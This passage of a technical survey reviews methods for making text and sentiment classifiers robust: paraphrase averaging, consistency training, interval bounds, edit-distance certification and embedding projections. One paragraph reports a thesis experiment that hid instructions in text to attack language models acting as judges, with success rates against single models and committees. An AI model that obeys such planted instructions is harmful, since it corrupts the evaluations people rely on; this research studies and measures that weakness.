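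Copies of training texts can also be full paraphrases, though these made Huang and Chang's classifier less accurate on ordinary sentences. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write extra training texts for emotion classifiers, assuming that a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original. This assumption is risky for emotions, because when GPT-4o turns a sarcastic complaint into praise, the copy keeps the label "anger" and the classifier learns to label praise as anger.

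### A penalty for disagreement

One can also train a model to agree with itself, which requires no human labels. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, do this for prompts that ask the same question in different words. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers each question under 4 to 15 prompt templates.
2. If more than half of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes the training label. Otherwise the method skips the question.
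3. Training raises the probability of the majority answer under every template.
4. The method averages the output probabilities of the templates that gave the majority answer most confidently, and penalizes the other templates for differing from that average.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q·log(q/q̄), where q is one template's probability for an output and q̄ is the confident templates' average. If that average is 0.9 for positive and 0.1 for negative, a template that gives 0.8 and 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.04, while one that gives 0.4 and 0.6 gets 0.75. Training therefore mostly adjusts the predictions that are far from the average.

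Hejabi and colleagues tested this on eleven datasets with a Qwen2.5 model of 3 billion parameters. The chance that two templates would produce the same answer rose from 66.9% to 78.5% on average, and the mean F1 score rose from 47.5 to 56.5. Nearly all of the improvement came from the majority label, since without the penalty, agreement was still 78.6% and F1 was 55.9.

A majority vote can't correct an error that most templates share. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

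None of the eleven datasets concerns sentiment, and the templates change the instruction, not the text. One could apply the method to sentiment by replacing the templates with paraphrases of a review. Graded scores would require a median instead of a majority vote, and the method would wrongly pull the scores together whenever a paraphrase was milder than the original.

### Averaging over paraphrases

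A user can average a classifier's scores over several paraphrases of a text, written by another program, without changing the classifier. *TATRA* (2026) includes a step of this kind for film and product reviews, with an instruction to keep tone and sentiment identical.

Suppose readers would give a review 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model scores four faithful paraphrases of it at 0.50, 0.54, 0.60 and 0.68, for a mean of 0.58. Another four paraphrases might average 0.60. The averages vary much less than the single scores, but both are at least 0.10 too low.

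In general, let b be the bias that all the paraphrases share and s the standard deviation of their scores around the biased value. If the deviations are independent, the average squared error of a mean of K scores is

b² + s²/K

Adding paraphrases shrinks only the second term. The table is based on b = −0.12, s = 0.08 and the assumption that the deviations follow a bell curve.

| Paraphrases averaged | Average difference between two such means | Typical error against readers |
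|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.126 |
| 16 | 0.023 | 0.122 |

Averaging a classifier's scores over sixteen paraphrases cuts the difference between two such means by three quarters but cuts the error by only about 15%, so someone who measured only stability would wrongly think the problem was almost solved.

Averaging over paraphrases can even increase the error if the model handles them worse than the original wording. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found this in robots that follow written instructions. The biases for paraphrased instructions were larger than the bias for the original, and they didn't cancel out. Averaging several sampled answers to the same instruction is safer in this respect, because it reduces the scatter without changing the bias.

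Averaging over paraphrases could improve or worsen sentiment classification. If paraphrases soften strong emotions, as the Basque translations did, their average will be too mild. But *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) found that a RoBERTa classifier labelled AI paraphrases of 5,000 Yelp reviews more accurately than the originals, and attributes this to the paraphrases' shorter and more typical wording. Such wording helps a classifier choose between positive and negative, but it may also erase the difference between a good review and an extremely enthusiastic one.

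### Interval bounds for synonyms

Proving something about all 10³¹ versions of a review requires treating them together. Jia and colleagues did this with interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of numbers through a network instead of single numbers.

An invented classifier represents each word by two numbers. It averages each number over the text, doubles the first average and subtracts the second. If the result is above zero, it labels the text positive. The text is "wonderful film", and the attacker may replace "wonderful" with "great" or "lovely", and "film" with "movie".

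| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| great | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| lovely | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| movie | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The proof goes as follows:

1. **Find the range for each word.** For the adjective, the first number lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and the second between 0.1 and 0.4. For the noun, the ranges are 0.0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3.
2. **Average the ranges.** The first average lies between 0.30 and 0.50, and the second between 0.15 and 0.35.
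3. **Compute the worst score.** The lowest possible result combines the smallest first average with the largest second one: 2 × 0.30 − 0.35 = 0.25. The highest is 2 × 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.85.

Since 0.25 is above zero, no allowed replacement can change the label. The original scores 0.80, so the proof also limits the score shift to 0.55.

The bound of 0.25 is safe but loose, since the lowest score among the six real combinations is 0.35, for "lovely movie". The bound is lower because it combines the low first number of "great" with the high second number of "lovely", although no single word has both. If the cutoff were 0.30, the proof would fail even though every version would keep its label.

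Real networks have more steps, but each step has a similar rule. ReLU, a common step, replaces negative numbers with zero, so the same replacement applies to both ends of the range. When two ranges are multiplied, the new range runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. The ranges become looser with each layer.

Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to have tight bounds. Training minimized a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst loss that the intervals allowed, starting with narrow ranges and widening them gradually. The network also learned to rearrange the word vectors so that each set of synonyms fitted into a smaller box. Without that step, they could prove the network correct on at most 52.2% of development reviews.

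The table gives results for the convolutional network on 1,000 test reviews.

| Training | Correct under attack | Proved correct for every replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four altered copies per review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of reviews that survive every replacement lies between the figures in the two columns. For the network trained with interval bounds, the gap is less than one percentage point, so the attack found nearly all the reviews that a replacement could break. For the one trained on altered copies, the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. The proofs for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, and the attack took over three hours.

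This training lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%. These figures are now out of date, and the method didn't work on larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reached 76.45% proved accuracy on IMDB with a different method, and reports that interval bounds were too loose to use with BERT because they grow exponentially with the model's depth.

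Synonym lists also limit how much stability such a proof should guarantee, because listed words can differ in sentiment. Jia and colleagues considered giving all neighbouring words the same vector, which would make any network immune to the replacements. But because each word's neighbours have other neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words would have shared one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Even a single replacement can change the meaning too much for a graded score, as when one of their examples replaces "best" with "better".

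### A bound for each changed character

Interval bounds need texts of fixed length, so they can't directly handle an inserted or deleted letter. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) bound how much each character edit can change the output. This is local stability with edit distance as d. The usual Lipschitz constants assume that inputs are lists of real numbers, so text needs its own distance (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026).

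Let g(x) be the raw score of the predicted label minus that of a rival label. If

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′)

for all texts x′, then the label can't switch to the rival until the number of edits reaches g(x)/G. With a margin of 2.6 and G = 1, two edits of any kind are safe. With several rivals, one takes the smallest such number.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues found G by calculating how much each layer can magnify a change and multiplying the results. In the first layer, inserting or deleting a character changes the input by the size of that character's vector, and replacing one changes it by the distance between the old and new characters' vectors. The largest of these values is the layer's constant. During training they divided each layer's output by its constant, which keeps G at or below 1.

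The networks process text character by character and have one convolutional layer. For each dataset, the table shows the version with the highest proved accuracy against one-character edits.

| | SST-2 sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without edits | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Correct for every one-character edit, by trying them all | 45.2% | 67.4% |
| Proved correct for every one-character edit | 18.7% | 31.4% |
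| Correct under an attack with two edits | 26.1% | 59.8% |
| Proved correct for every two-character edit | 1.8% | 5.9% |

The proof fails to cover more than half of the texts that are safe against any one-character edit. But it is fast, because it runs the network once instead of testing every variant, and an SST-2 sentence can have over 30,000 one-character variants. Interval bounds, adapted to the same task, proved that 61.5% of the IMDB reviews would stay correctly classified, but they took longer than trying every variant and couldn't handle two edits.

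Training for stability also lowered accuracy far more here than in the synonym experiment. With ordinary training, networks of the same design labelled 86% to 89% of held-out SST-2 sentences correctly, but their G was between 129 and 2,850, and the method could prove nothing about any sentence. With G held at 1, accuracy was 63% to 67%. A program that gave every sentence the same label would have had a proved accuracy of 55.7% on that data, higher than any of these networks.

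A proof of stability can also guarantee an error, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with images. "The room is now clean" and "The room is not clean" differ by one letter, so a classifier proven to keep a positive label for the first under every one-character edit must wrongly label the second positive too.

The method doesn't cover transformers, the design behind BERT and the GPT models. They take tokens as input instead of characters, and one wrong letter can change how a word is split into tokens. Standard transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe both obstacles as open problems.

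### From local sensitivity to overall robustness

In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Maloyan works out what a local bound would imply for a language model. The measure D is how far the model's next-token probabilities move when its input changes, averaged over the tokens of a fixed answer. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Each input's worst case is the largest D among all variants within a distance ε, and the robustness R is 1 minus the average of these worst cases.

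The main result on sensitivity is that if D(x, x′) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every input x and every variant x′ within ε, then

R ≥ 1 − Lε

Every variant is within ε of the original, so D is at most Lε for each one, and the average of the worst cases is also at most Lε. If L is 0.02 per edited token and the attacker may edit three tokens, R is at least 0.94. Maloyan calls the proof a direct substitution and considers the bound useful because it identifies what a defence should aim for. The bound does not provide a way to find L for an actual model.

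A high R doesn't establish local stability for any particular text. A model with R = 0.95 has an average worst case of 0.05, but up to 10% of inputs could still have a worst case of 0.5.

D also doesn't take into account the order of scores. Suppose a model writes its sentiment score as one token and puts all its probability on that token, both before and after an edit. D for that token is 1 whether the edit changes the score from 0.7 to 0.8 or from 0.7 to 0.1. A small D indicates that a graded score is stable, but a large D doesn't show whether the score moved a little or a lot.

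Maloyan reviews most of the training methods described above, along with adversarial training, which uses the most damaging edits a search can find, and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a more robust one. Maloyan also proves that when the probabilities of several models are averaged, the combined model's D is at most the average of its members' values, provided all are measured for the same answer. The combined D can still be higher than that of the most stable member, so adding an unstable model to a stable one may reduce stability.

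In the experiments, Maloyan hid instructions and distractions in text to attack language models that judge other models' answers. A search for effective attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against one small model and 19.3% of the time against a voting committee of seven. The bound doesn't apply to these attacks because they go far beyond small edits, and none of the datasets Maloyan lists is for sentiment.

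### Scoring along a sentiment direction

To avoid converting class probabilities to scores, Lyngbaek and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a network that turns each sentence into a vector and places similar sentences close together. They averaged the vectors of 204 clearly positive sentences and of 168 clearly negative ones, and took the direction from the negative average to the positive one. A new sentence's score is the position of its vector along that direction:

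score(x) = e(x) · v

where e(x) is the sentence's vector and v is the direction, scaled to length 1.

On literary sentences in Danish and English, the projection scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for the best classifier with converted probabilities. On a broader English collection, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.65, though the projection did worse on letters (0.62 against 0.69).

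The formula has a useful consequence for stability. Because v has length 1, the score can never move farther than the vector does:

|score(x) − score(x′)| ≤ ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖

So the score has local stability with L = 1 if d is the encoder's own distance. If an edit moves the vector by 0.05, the score moves by at most 0.05. But how much an edit moves the vector depends on the encoder. If a typing error moves the vector a long way, the score may change a lot too, and if the encoder places "clean" and "not clean" close together, the score can't separate them.

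Lyngbaek and colleagues didn't test how their scores respond to edits. Their closest comparison used machine translation, and the scores' correlation with human ratings was 0.68 for the original Danish texts and 0.65 for the English translations. The ranking stayed fairly similar even though all the words changed, but a correlation doesn't show how far individual scores moved. A direct test would require only the encoder and a set of paraphrases that people have checked.

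### Why the proofs stop short of paraphrase

A classifier could be provably stable under every synonym swap and every two-character edit and still give opposite labels to "The waiter was very helpful" and "Our server went out of his way for us." Swapping synonyms cannot turn one sentence into the other because they differ in length and structure, and they are dozens of character edits apart.

Such changes are common in practice. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, between 11.5% and 17.7% of the Yelp reviews got a different label after an AI paraphrase, depending on the classifier and the paraphrasing model, even though the paraphrases weren't selected to cause errors. Accuracy mostly rose, so some of the new labels were corrections, but the proofs above don't cover any of the paraphrases that changed a label. Maloyan also warns that a model robust to token substitutions can remain vulnerable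 to paraphrase.

Some guarantees cover a somewhat wider set of edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite methods that classify many randomly changed copies of a text and combine the results. These methods can cover inserted, deleted and reordered words as well as synonyms, but their guarantees hold only with high probability.

Stability under paraphrase is harder to prove because nobody can list all the sentences that mean the same as a given one. A proof would need a rule for deciding which sentences count as paraphrases. In practice, that rule would be another model's measure of semantic distance, which has its own errors, as in the eigenvalue bound for FinBERT.
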